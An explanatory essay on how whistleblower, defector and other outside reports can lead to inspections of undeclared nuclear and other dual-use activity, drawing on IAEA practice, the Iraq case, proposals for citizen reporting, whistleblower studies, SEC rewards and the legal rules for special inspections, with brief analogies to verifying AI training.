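# Outsider and Whistleblower Reports as Triggers for Inspection of Undeclared Dual-Use Activity

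## Why inspectors depend on information from outside

International agreements that restrict dangerous technology often provide for inspections. The best-known inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its inspectors work mainly from each state's own list of its nuclear material and plants, which they check by visiting, counting and measuring. *Undeclared activity* is work that a state should have listed but did not, and inspectors who follow the list are unlikely to find it.

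People outside official channels have often revealed hidden programmes. An *outside report* is information about suspected undeclared activity from a person or group not acting for a government. It may be true, mistaken or invented, and its source can rarely order an inspection. Whether one follows depends on the rules of the agreement and on whether officials believe the report.

Part of the difficulty is that permitted and prohibited work can look alike. *Dual-use activity* is work whose equipment, materials or methods can serve either purpose. A centrifuge plant raises the share of the easily split isotope in uranium, either to the level a power station needs or to the higher level a bomb needs. Countries that export nuclear goods keep a list of dual-use items, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes as things that could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive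 or to a fuel cycle outside inspection. In biology, a steel vessel that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari give the example of a cluster of graphics processors, which can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They contrast it with sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use. An inspector who finds sarin has more or less finished, but one who finds processors still has to judge whether what they produce is dangerous. *Compute* is the processing capacity, or the number of operations, used to train or run an AI model. A *training run* is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its data. A *data centre* is a building full of computers, with the power supply and cooling they need.

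### Correct and complete

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, a state without nuclear weapons accepts inspection of all its nuclear material. It sends the IAEA an initial report within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect, and then reports any changes. In a routine inspection, inspectors compare these reports with the plant's records and check the material's location, identity, quantity and composition. They have access only to agreed "strategic points" in the plant. They usually give at least a day's notice for places with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week's notice elsewhere.

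This kind of checking is good enough to have a formula. Suppose a store holds N containers, and a thief would have to empty at least D of them to collect the amount that worries the IAEA. If the inspectors will tolerate a probability β of missing the theft, they should check

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

containers, rounded up. With 200 containers and D equal to 10, a 90% chance of picking at least one emptied container takes 42 checks, a 50% chance takes 14 and a 20% chance takes 5. (Those are the three levels that the IAEA commonly uses. The real odds are somewhat lower, because a measurement can fail to expose a bad container.)

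The formula cannot be applied to a building that nobody has mentioned, because N counts only the containers on the list. *IAEA safeguards and detection of undeclared nuclear activities*, a conference paper from the Netherlands Energy Research Foundation, makes roughly this complaint. It says that accounting for declared material had reached a high level of quantified performance, but that the system still needed a detection probability for activities that states had not declared.

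The usual terms for the two tasks are *correctness* and *completeness*. A declaration is correct if the things on it are as the state describes them, and complete if it leaves out nothing that belongs on it. According to IAEA training slides, correctness supports the claim that declared material has stayed in peaceful use, and completeness supports the claim that there is no undeclared material or activity. Correctness is easier to check, but inspectors still need the state to give them access. The European Union complained in a June 2026 statement, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, that the IAEA could not verify highly enriched uranium that Iran had already declared.

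### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the treaty, accepted inspections and spent about a decade on a weapons programme that the inspectors did not detect. Jacques Baute, who later ran the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* (2004) that most of the clandestine work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the nuclear research centre that inspectors had been visiting all along.

In a policy paper for the Washington Institute, an American think tank, Chen Zak quotes Dimitri Perricos, who headed the IAEA's inspection team in Iraq. Perricos said that before the war inspectors had seen three or four buildings: two reactors, a small store and a laboratory-scale fabrication plant. Afterwards they found another area, which none of them had ever visited, where Iraq had done most of its secret development work. In a transcript from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the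 United States, someone who helped to prepare the 1991 inspections recalls that the earlier inspectors went under heavy escort to two or three facilities, and that earth banks 30 to 40 metres high around the site blocked their view. Iraq had raised the banks to protect the site from air attack after Israel struck its Osirak reactor in 1981.

Zak estimates that the programme cost 10 to 15 billion dollars and employed about 20,000 people, and counts thirty sites with nuclear activity, compared with one declared site. The paper gives no source for these numbers, so they are safest treated as orders of magnitude, but even a programme a tenth of that size would have been a large one for inspectors to miss.

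Zak attributes the inspectors' failure to detect Iraq's undeclared activity to the law, arguing that the IAEA had the right to inspect only declared sites. This is true of routine inspections but too strong as a general statement. Iraq's agreement covered all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, whether or not Iraq had declared it, and such agreements also allow special inspections at other locations. An article in the IAEA's own *Bulletin* gives what seems a more accurate account, that the agency had the right and the duty to cover all such material but its system had "limited capability" to test whether declarations were complete. Baute adds that governments generally assumed a state that had signed the treaty would comply with it, and nobody had built a system to catch one that was lying.

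The difference between a correct declaration and a complete one mattered again after the war. The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave inspectors sweeping access, and on 27 April Iraq submitted a new declaration. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), it covered only material Iraq had declared before and omitted much larger amounts that Iraq had acquired or produced in secret. An inspector could have confirmed every entry and still been badly wrong about what Iraq held.

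Completeness is much easier to verify when the state wants it checked. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons. According to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, the country invited the IAEA to every site of the former programme to confirm the details and the dismantling. In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors first had to find the sites.

The IAEA has since gained more tools, chiefly the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that gives it wider information and access. Even so, its conclusions for 2025 still covered only declared material in many states. Elbalad News' *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic summary of the agency's annual statement, reports that 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. For 75 of them, the IAEA could conclude that *all* nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For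 the other 63, and for 32 states without the protocol, it reached that conclusion only for the material they had declared. The IAEA was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed in the 63, and the weaker conclusion is not an accusation against any state in either group.

### Three streams of information

The IAEA sorts its information about a state into three streams. The state itself provides one, through accounting reports, plant designs and notices of shipments. Another comes from the agency's own work, which in 2025 included nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

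Everything else is "other relevant information", which has two main parts. Open-source information is publicly available material, such as news, scientific papers, trade records and commercial satellite images (the agency acquired more than 2,800 of these images in 2025). Third-party information is what another state, an organisation or an individual volunteers to the agency about a state. An outside report can be either kind, since an engineer's account is third-party information if sent to the IAEA and open-source information if published in a newspaper.

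The IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation* calls third-party information "a very small part" of what the agency has, and most of the rest comes from the inspected states. That small part can still be valuable, because a state's accounting reports on its declared plants, however numerous, contain nothing about a plant it has left out of them. Someone who worked at the undeclared plant can give inspectors its address in one sentence.

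In December 1991, Hans Blix, then director general of the IAEA, told its governing board that inspectors cannot search a whole country blindly, so if a state hides something, they need other information about where to look. He acknowledged that people might offer information for ulterior motives, but he thought refusing it would be a worse mistake. The agency would have to examine the information critically before deciding whether to inspect.

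Suspicion can also begin with the inspectors' own work, as it did in North Korea, where the IAEA's measurements did not fit the country's initial report. But the agency used another government's satellite pictures to pick out the two undeclared sites it asked to see in 1993. Baute argues that there were quite numerous open sources on Iraq in the late 1980s, and that the world could have taken notice before the invasion of Kuwait if the agency had been able to combine them with information from other states and a fuller declaration. This is a judgment made in hindsight by an official arguing for a stronger inspectorate, but it suggests that part of the failure lay in assembling information that was already available.

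The IAEA now assembles this information routinely, and its analysts check the three streams for inconsistencies. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how software collects the open-source material, gathering news, papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to confirm or discard.

Krawec also considers which of the agency's tools could have AI counterparts. A public database of company announcements, research papers, chip shipments and leaks scores high on feasibility because independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent. An inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest equivalent to a nuclear declaration, scores low because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. For AI, the third stream could therefore exist well before the other two, which is the reverse of the nuclear order. "Undeclared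 training" also has no strict meaning until some agreement creates a duty to declare.

### Who counts as outside

A *whistleblower* is an insider (an employee, contractor, official or supplier) who discloses a suspected violation. A *defector* is an insider who has left the accused state and discloses from abroad, as an Iraqi did in 1991. An exile group opposes its home government and passes on information from its contacts inside the country. Journalists gather and publish what other people know. An independent imagery analyst studies commercial satellite pictures; Zak's paper, for example, starts from newly published photographs of two sites in Iran. Victims of incidents, such as a villager who falls ill after a leak, may know nothing about the programme but carry physical evidence of it.

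The IAEA's definition of third-party information covers state intelligence as well as private reports, but the two differ. Governments have spies, intercepts and export-licence records that no private group can match, and Baute credits some of the dramatic discoveries in Iraq to sensitive information from member states. A government may also have the legal right to request an inspection of another state, which a private person generally lacks, but it may be unwilling to use that right. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that formal challenge inspections, in which one treaty member demands an inspection of another, go unused when the suspect has a great power as its patron. They conclude that checks on AI should not depend on a state being willing to accuse. Their short post does not set out the cases, but governments have a clear incentive to protect their alliances, which whistleblowers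 do not share.

The distinction between government and private sources is less clear when a government passes information through a private group. Putting the group's name on the report hides how the government got the information and lets it avoid the diplomatic consequences of an open accusation. The group gains attention and may sincerely believe the information. Inspectors may mistake the report for independent testimony, and if the same government then "confirms" it through official channels, they may count the same information twice.

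Outsiders can also make things up. No inspectors were in Iraq from 1998 to 2002, and Baute, writing about those years, warns that anyone can embellish or invent a story that nobody can then verify. He also asks how many of the worries that defectors raised would have been easy for inspectors to resolve if they had been there. Inspectors need outsiders to tell them where to look, but it may take an inspection to verify what an outsider claims.

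### From report to finding

Suppose a technician at an undeclared enrichment plant decides to talk. The technician is the *source*, and the report can contain only what someone in that job could have seen. The report then needs a *channel*, such as a letter to the IAEA, a newspaper, an exile group or a foreign embassy. The technician has no *standing*, the legal right to request or order an inspection, so a person or body that has it must take up the report. They have to judge its *credibility*, or how likely it is to be true given who tells it and what else fits. Then comes a *decision* on whether to inspect, made by weighing the strength of the report against cost, diplomacy and the risk of being publicly wrong. If the decision is yes and the accused state lets the inspectors in, an *inspection* follows. It ends in a *finding*, which may be a violation, an innocent explanation, or nothing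 conclusive either way.

In practice, the steps do not always follow this order, since officials often weigh credibility before anyone has worked out who has standing. A report can also fail at any step for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. The technician may be right about the plant but know no one to tell, or may reach an official who believes the report but has no power to send an inspector.

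## Who reports, what they can know and why they speak

A technician at an undeclared enrichment plant knows the plant better than any outsider, but may be unable to tell whether it breaks an agreement. Someone who tends centrifuges can describe the building, the shifts, the number of machines in a hall and the people who give the orders, but has probably never seen the documents that show whether the state has declared the plant. The technician can also only guess what the government wants the uranium for, unless he or she measures enrichment levels or knows someone who does. By contrast, the official who drafts the declaration may know that something is missing from it without ever having visited the site.

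### What each source can see

Portnoy (1971) argues in *Arms Control Procedure* that a worker can make a weapon part without knowing what it is for. In a state that tells people only what their job requires, few workers may recognise a violation. Portnoy is answering the argument that secret weapons programmes must leak, which usually rests on the number of workers they need. The version Portnoy cites starts from the V-2, a fairly simple German rocket with more than 80,000 parts, and concludes that so many people make the parts of such a weapon that no government could keep every potential informant from working on them.

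Suppliers abroad have the same difficulty. In 2004 investigators looked into a Malaysian precision-engineering firm over its alleged role in making parts for Libya's uranium enrichment. The case comes up in a debate among Ibrahim, Rajagopalan and Ibrahim in *The potential and pitfalls of societal verification*. A machinist in such a firm can see the dimensions, material and quantity on an order but has to guess who the final customer is.

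A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose N people understand that the work is a violation, and each independently has a probability p of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a thousand, a programme with 1,000 such people has a 63% chance of producing at least one report, and one with 20 has a 2% chance. These figures assume that people decide independently, but fear and loyalty tend to affect a whole workforce at once, so the true chances are probably lower. N can also be far smaller than the number of employees, which may help to explain how a programme as large as Iraq's stayed hidden from inspectors.

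The size of N depends on what the agreement forbids. Portnoy thinks a state could hardly evade a freeze on missile numbers without many thousands of its citizens knowing, but that a small group of scientists and politicians might evade a ban on all nuclear weapons by assembling three or four suitcase-sized warheads. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the American atomic bomb and later helped found Pugwash, a movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, is more optimistic. In *Societal Verification* (1993), he argues that even keeping a hidden arsenal takes many specialists and complex facilities. Portnoy's example seems most plausible where the nuclear material already exists, since a state that has to produce it needs a plant and people to run it.

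Colleagues outside the programme can notice that something has changed. Rotblat wanted organisations of scientists to keep a register of specialists, recording who changed jobs and who stopped publishing. He also listed signs such as a new university project without a proper justification, recruitment beyond what a project's stated purpose needs, and bulk purchases of certain equipment. Observers have to infer a secret project from these changes in staffing and spending, and the inference may be wrong. A physicist who stops publishing may have gone to work on a bomb or moved into university administration.

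Neighbours see construction, convoys and, if something leaks, sick animals or people. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton University, distinguishes their reports from those of insiders because neighbours observe a programme through its effects on the surrounding area. They may want compensation, medical care or an end to the leak, and they can want these things without having any view about arms control.

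A defector has an insider's knowledge only up to the day of departure. If the plant later moves, expands or closes, the defector will hear of it second-hand, if at all. Leaving makes it safer to speak, but a defector who is asking for asylum, an income or a job also has a reason to seem important, and may be tempted to report what colleagues said as something they saw themselves.

An exile group has usually seen nothing itself and relies on contacts, whom it often cannot name without endangering them. The story may change a little with each person who passes it on. But the group can combine accounts from different people, such as a driver and a clerk, to work out something that neither of them knew. Its members commonly want a change of regime, which gives them reason to search harder than anyone else and to publish before they are sure.

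Journalists can combine sources and examine documents, but they have rarely been inside the facility they report on. They want a story they can publish, and to get it they may promise their source confidentiality, which leaves inspectors with an article but no source to question.

Imagery analysts see roofs, fences, roads and cooling equipment, often over several years, and infer what is going on underneath. The Princeton report raises concerns about how analysts choose where to look. Most of them work in the United States and Western Europe and tend to study countries that already concern those governments, a habit the report describes with the borrowed term "selective gaze". A government's suspicion leads an analyst to buy images, the published analysis leads to calls for an investigation, and the investigation raises new questions for analysts to pursue. Analysts may sincerely want to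 inform the public and still add little independent evidence about which countries deserve attention.

Motives for reporting are often mixed. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician in Israel's nuclear programme, disclosed details of it in 1986 and served 18 years in prison. According to *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Mian, Patton and Glaser, 2017), he argued at his trial that he had needed to force Israel to admit to the programme and open it to inspection, so that it could disarm. This is a motive of conscience, but he could act on it only by seeking publicity, so the two aims cannot usefully be separated. A selfish motive may make inspectors more careful with a report, but the location it gives may still be correct.

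### Making it a duty to report

Leo Szilard, another physicist from the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 about what citizens could contribute to inspection. In the late 1950s Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman, working independently, turned the idea into a plan that became known as "inspection by the people". Individuals would tell an international authority about violations by their own governments or their neighbours.

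Bohn proposed that an arms control agreement oblige each government to make it a crime to violate the agreement or to hide information about a violation from the international agency. Governments would also have to publicise these laws, and failure to do so would itself be a major violation. Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn's proposed revision of the United Nations Charter would have required anyone with information about a violation to report it at once to a UN Inspection Service. The General Assembly would arrange rewards, and asylum for informants and their families, and no nation could penalise them. In 1961 Szilard suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and could reclaim if the information turned out to be invalid.

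Looking back a decade later, Portnoy set out what such a scheme needs to work. Enough people must come across violations, recognise them and be willing to report them. They also need a safe way to report, and the authority must be able to tell true reports from false ones.

Most of the early proposals dealt with how informants could report safely, and some now look dated. Bohn suggested telephone offices across each country, so that people could call anonymously even if the state tapped the lines. Szilard imagined offices where informants could walk in with their families, make a statement and receive asylum. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung asked his colleagues to design a free radio for every household, tuned to the authority's wavelength. Portnoy preferred Melman's idea of using the ordinary post. The authority could send test letters from all over a country to its own public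 address, and if they failed to arrive or arrived opened, that would be evidence of a violation. This would check the channel without anyone having to trust the government, but it relies on the government being unable to pick out the test letters.

Willingness to report is harder to establish. In 1958 pollsters asked people in the United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan, France and India whether citizens should have a duty to report secret attempts to make forbidden weapons, and whether they would do so themselves. Rotblat writes that opinion in all six countries decisively favoured the duty, and that at least half of those interviewed said they would report. Among scientists and engineers, who made up only about 1.5% of respondents, 84% were willing, compared with 69% of the rest. A Norwegian survey in 1964 also found overwhelming support.

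Portnoy noticed a flaw in the 1958 poll, which asked what people would do if they knew that "someone" in their country was secretly trying to make the weapons. Many respondents may have pictured a criminal gang, but the plan was about reporting one's own government. Answering a pollster also carries no risk. Nikita Khrushchev risked about as little in September 1960, when a scientist asked whether he would turn whole populations into an inspection force. He solemnly assured the scientist that he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time.

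Interest then faded until the end of the Cold War, when Rotblat revived the idea under the name *societal verification*. He defined it as monitoring compliance with treaties by non-technological means, involving the whole community or large groups within it. He thought verification that is 90 to 95% effective is generally enough for ordinary weapons. But in a world that had abolished nuclear weapons, he argued, a state that hid even a few could blackmail the others, so the error would have to be close to zero. He did not believe that instruments and inspectors could achieve this alone.

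To close the gap, every citizen would have a legal right and a civic duty to report attempted violations to the international authority. The treaty would require every member to write both into national law. States could then no longer prosecute informants for treason, and the duty would give informants an answer to colleagues who asked why anyone would do such a thing.

In 2017, about 130 states negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which is still the only treaty on nuclear disarmament. Mian and colleagues urged them to include what they called a "Rotblat clause", which would require national laws that oblige citizens to report prohibited activities and protect those who do. According to the Princeton report, the clause "was not agreed", even though the negotiating states were presumably friendlier to the idea than the nuclear powers would have been.

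### Loyalty, fear and hoaxes

The most obvious objection is that the scheme asks people to inform on their own side. Rotblat acknowledged that children will not tell on their siblings, and that trade unions ostracise members who report unfair practices. He replied that people have repeatedly extended their loyalties to larger groups without giving up the smaller ones, and that nuclear weapons now made loyalty to mankind necessary. He thought scientists were already close to feeling this loyalty, and that a law would remove much of the stigma of informing for everyone else.

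Portnoy had less faith in the law. A government that is violating a treaty gives its citizens contradictory instructions, one in law and another in practice, and he expected most people to respond by doing nothing, especially if a change in circumstances seemed to justify the violation. He thought the best hope was for people to see the agreement as good for their own country, so that patriotism would give them a reason to report.

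That hope looks weaker outside the West. In the debate among Ibrahim and colleagues, Rajeswari Pillai Rajagopalan of India observes that many people in developing countries see arms control as a tool of Western domination. She adds that encouraging citizens of some countries to take part may be irresponsible, because officials may treat them as national security threats even if they have broken no law. Ibrahim Said Ibrahim of Egypt mentions resentment of Israel's nuclear monopoly and wonders whether campaigns for citizen reporting could lead some people to hide what they know.

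Jamal Khaer Ibrahim, a Malaysian, suggests appealing to self-interest instead. Malaysia passed a strict export-control law in 2010, partly because of the Libyan affair, and engineers who fear its heavy penalties have a reason to help even if disarmament doesn't interest them. This seems plausible for a company that receives a strange order. It would do little to motivate someone in a state weapons laboratory, whose government wants the work to continue.

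Treason law is a more concrete obstacle. Both superpowers severely punished the disclosure of national security information. Portnoy conceded that even if they repealed those laws, nobody could protect an informant from ostracism or quiet harassment. He argued that suppressing informants would be evidence of a violation, and that the authority could make spot checks for it. But a government can arrest an informant on a pretext such as tax evasion, and the authority would then have to prove the real reason.

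Closed societies combine all these problems, and Rotblat used Saddam Hussein's Iraq to test his scheme. He supposed that nearly every state had joined a treaty with a reporting clause. If Iraq refused to join, he argued, other states would treat this as a declaration that it wanted the bomb and respond with sanctions and import controls. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory where citizens could report, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. The argument is good on the first option but too hopeful on the second. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and cheated anyway, and the secret police can watch who enters a monitoring office.

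Portnoy collected some reasons to expect more reports from closed societies. An autocracy may produce more people with a grievance, and some scientists of any nationality care more about their field than about their government. He also thought that the publicity could be useful even if few people ever reported. A state that has spent years telling its citizens that a treaty is good for them, and that they must report violations, would find it awkward to recruit them to violate it. This might be the strongest argument for the scheme, because it does not depend on anyone taking the risk of reporting.

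Some false reports would come from well-meaning people who had misunderstood what they saw. Others could come from a government that was planning to cheat and wanted to overwhelm the authority with worthless reports first, a tactic that both Portnoy and Rotblat foresaw. Rotblat proposed disregarding every anonymous report, checking the person's good faith before acting, and perhaps punishing deliberate falsehoods.

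Portnoy looked for an institution that already handled complaints from individuals, and found the European Commission on Human Rights. It had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953. It declared about 95% of them inadmissible without troubling the governments concerned, rejected about 150 more after hearing from those governments, and passed on only about 18 cases. For arms control he proposed a similar filter:

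1. The authority would forward each report to a rival of the accused state, which would compare it with its own satellite pictures and other intelligence and drop most of them.
2. The accused state would have to answer the reports that survived, with documents or, if necessary, an inspection.
3. If it could not or would not clear the matter up, sanctions would follow.

The weakness is that the rival state judges the reports. It would learn legitimate military secrets, it might demand inspections to spy, and it might drop a true report for diplomatic reasons. Portnoy saw the first two dangers and recommended that states use popular reporting only as a supplement until they had more confidence in it.

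### What thirty whistleblowers had in common

This debate had little evidence about people who had actually reported something. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) supplies some, although its cases involve ordinary domestic wrongdoing and its aim is to help design a reporting office for AI rules. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and the other from the Government Accountability Project, a Washington group that works with whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence (20%) and energy (17%). Beri typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on a case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

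Many results are ranges because the sources left some cases unclear. The low end counts every unclear case as a no, and the high end counts every one as a yes.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Insider in the organisation at fault | at least 90% |
| Knew the general nature and scope of the wrongdoing | at least 90% |
| Complicit in it | 20–33% |
| At least partly moral motive | at least 87% |
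| Grudge as a motive | at least 33% |
| Money as a motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The typical person who reported was a well-educated employee in their forties at a large organisation. About 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Half of the whistleblowers first went to someone inside their organisation, but by their last attempt at least 83% had gone to someone outside. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

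Beri and Baker also found that fear of retaliation had held people back in 43 to 83% of cases, social pressure in 47 to 77%, and doubt that anyone would act on the report in 40 to 83%. The ranges are wide because sources describe why people spoke more often than why they hesitated. Of the three, an international authority could do most about the doubt, since it depends on what the authority has done with earlier reports.

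The moral motive is the most surprising result, but people who have just exposed their employer have every reason to claim it. Beri and Baker say they allowed for this by comparing several accounts of each case and considering what else the person stood to gain. They also cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who gave integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives even though they had sued under a law that entitled them to 15 to 25% of any money recovered. But those motives were self-reported, and coding motives from press reports, as Beri and Baker did, takes a lot of judgement. It is safer to read their 87% as showing that few of the whistleblowers they studied *appeared* to act from self-interest alone. At least a third of that group also seemed to have a grudge.

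The low figure for money as a motive is also hard to generalize from, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The sample mostly shows what people do when no reward is on offer.

The sample has larger limits, most of which Beri and Baker state. It contains only famous cases in which the report had some effect, and about 73% of them are American. An anonymous whistleblower is less likely to become famous, so the real share who seek anonymity is probably well above 13%. The share of insiders may also be inflated, as the US financial regulator's figure is 62%. Even if the sample were perfectly representative, 30 cases are so few that a result of 26 out of 30 is compatible with a true share from about 70% to 95%, and 8 out of 30 with one from about 14% to 44%.

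The biggest gap in the data for judging outside reports is that lists of notable whistleblowers leave out people who were wrong. We therefore cannot use the data to estimate how often reports are false, or whether sincere people are mistaken less often than bitter ones. The data do show that people suffer for speaking out even in a country with courts and a free press, and a defence worker in a police state presumably faces worse.

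### Paying and protecting people who report

The best-known attempt to change that calculation is in finance. A 2010 law allows the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the country's stock markets, to reward whistleblowers. A person qualifies by volunteering original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with penalties above one million dollars. The reward is between 10 and 30% of the money the SEC actually collects, and it comes from a fund financed by wrongdoers' penalties.

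Within that range, the SEC pays more for significant information and for help with the investigation. It pays less to people who waited too long or took part in the offence. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it cut eight awards for delay and four for involvement, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). People who took part can still receive an award, which makes sense because those who know most about a fraud have often helped with it.

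In fiscal 2026, the latest year with totals, the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. The year before, it received about 27,000 tips and awarded just over $60 million to 48 people.

The tip counts make reporting look more widespread than it is, because the same two people have sent a large share of the tips each year. The SEC's report gives their share for 2025, and Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* gives it for the two years before.

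| Fiscal year | All tips | From the same two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | just under 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

Excluding those two individuals, the number of tips hardly changed between 2023 and 2024 and then rose by more than a third. Portnoy and Rotblat feared that a hostile state would flood the system, and these two persistent individuals nearly did so. The SEC can bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five in 2025, but people it bars can still send tips. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblowers' lawyers now see AI leading to a surge of tips, although the SEC's total for 2026 does not show one.

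The SEC does not publish the share of tips that turned out to be accurate, and the ratio of 65 awards to 26,000 tips, about one in 400, does not measure it. Awards usually concern tips from earlier years, a true tip about a small offence earns nothing, and the SEC may lack the staff to pursue a good one. Beri and Baker cite criticism that between 30 and 50 employees have to sift the tens of thousands of tips that arrive each year. The SEC also brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 784 in 2023, while tips went up, so the ratio depends heavily on how much the agency decides to do.

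Experimental evidence suggests that rewards bring in more reports, according to a 2023 literature review by Wallmeier that Beri and Baker cite. The SEC's record cannot show whether this is true, because its programme has no comparison group. Tips kept rising while total awards fell from about 600 million dollars in 2023 to about 60 million in 2025, but this may only mean that people do not follow the annual totals, or that they hope for one of the large awards.

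The effect on quality is much less clear. One worry is that payment weakens the moral motive, so that people who would have spoken from conscience now feel like bounty hunters. Wallmeier found the experiments on this conflicting. The other worry is invented reports, and here Beri and Baker draw on theoretical work by Givati (2016), who argues that what matters is how often false reports succeed, however many people send them. The reasoning can be written in one line. Let g be what a company gains by breaking the rule and F the fine. Let p be the chance of a fine if it breaks the rule, and q the chance of a fine if it obeys and someone falsely accuses it. Obeying pays when

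g < (p − q) × F

Rewards raise p by bringing in true reports, but they may also raise q by bringing in false ones, so they help as long as p rises by more than q. If false accusations succeeded as often as true ones, p would equal q and nobody would have a reason to obey. An inspectorate has an advantage because a report to it leads first to a visit, and a visit that can clear the innocent keeps q low. But each false report still takes up inspectors' time and reduces the accused state's secrecy.

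Givati also finds that the best reward grows with the violator's gain and with what the informant stands to lose. It must stay below the fine, or the company and the informant could arrange a violation and share the amount by which the reward exceeds the fine. For a hidden weapons programme, both the gain and the informant's potential loss are enormous, which suggests a very large reward, but a treaty body generally has no fines to pay it from. Szilard wanted the accused government to pay, but a guilty one would have no obvious reason to do so. Portnoy asked how an informant still living under that government could receive the money. Rotblat doubted that rewards were suitable and feared they would encourage false reports.

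Beri and Baker recommend that employers be banned from retaliating and that people who receive threats get witness protection. These measures work when the employer is separate from the state, but a state that is itself the violator would have to enforce the ban against itself. Asylum avoids some of this difficulty because the host country provides it, after the informant has left. Beri and Baker suggest the S visa, which the United States could grant to foreigners who report violations abroad.

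Anonymity might therefore be worth more than any legal protection. Beri and Baker want an office that accepts anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform, because a violator cannot punish an informant it cannot identify. Rotblat would have rejected such reports because the authority could not examine an unknown informant's good faith. An office that knew the informant's name but kept it from everyone else would address much of both concerns, if informants trusted it to keep the secret and could reach it unobserved. Writing about social media in WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*, Bryan Lee warns that states control the gateways to the internet, and that computer scientists have traced supposedly anonymous data back to the people who posted it.

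## The legal routes from a report to an inspection

Each agreement gives the power to order an inspection to particular bodies, usually governments, and not to informants. It also sets conditions on the use of that power. The IAEA's staff can act on a letter from a stranger, but most other international officials cannot act until a member state makes a formal request. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a state cannot base its request on what a witness has told it.

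### Special inspections

Non-nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty sign safeguards agreements based on a model known as INFCIRC/153, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). Paragraph 73 allows the IAEA to make a *special inspection*, one that goes beyond the routine number of visits or the routine places. The IAEA may do this to check a "special report", which a state must send if it may have lost nuclear material. It may also do so if it considers that the information it has from the state, including the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections, is not adequate for the agency to do its job.

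An outside report would have to rely on the ground of inadequate information. Paragraph 73 does not restrict the sources of the IAEA's doubts, so a technician's account of a hidden plant can contribute, but only indirectly, by making the state's own declaration look inadequate.

Under paragraph 77, the IAEA and the state must then consult "forthwith", and the IAEA may obtain the extra access "in agreement with the State", but there is no deadline. If they disagree, the state can take the question to the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors, and either side can go to arbitration. Paragraph 18 of the IAEA's model text provides a faster procedure. If the Board decides that some action by the state is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to take it without delay, even during a dispute.

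Lawyers and inspectors disagree about what happens if the state still says no. Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?*, a blog post about an Iranian military site, argues that a special inspection is only a request. It says that to "call upon" a state in international law normally means to urge it, so a refusal would breach no obligation and would give the Board no reason to go to the UN Security Council. The post criticises several specialists who had assumed the opposite, including James Acton, Mark Fitzpatrick and Pierre Goldschmidt. The three wrote in 2009 that the IAEA should demand a special inspection in Syria and that the Board should find Syria in non-compliance if it refused.

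Inspectors cannot enter without the state's agreement, as the post says, but refusal is riskier for the state than the post suggests. Under paragraph 19, the Board can report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. The Board does not have to show that the refusal itself was a breach, and the state cannot take the finding to arbitration. The post also assumes that the IAEA's job is limited to declared material, which the model agreement does not support.

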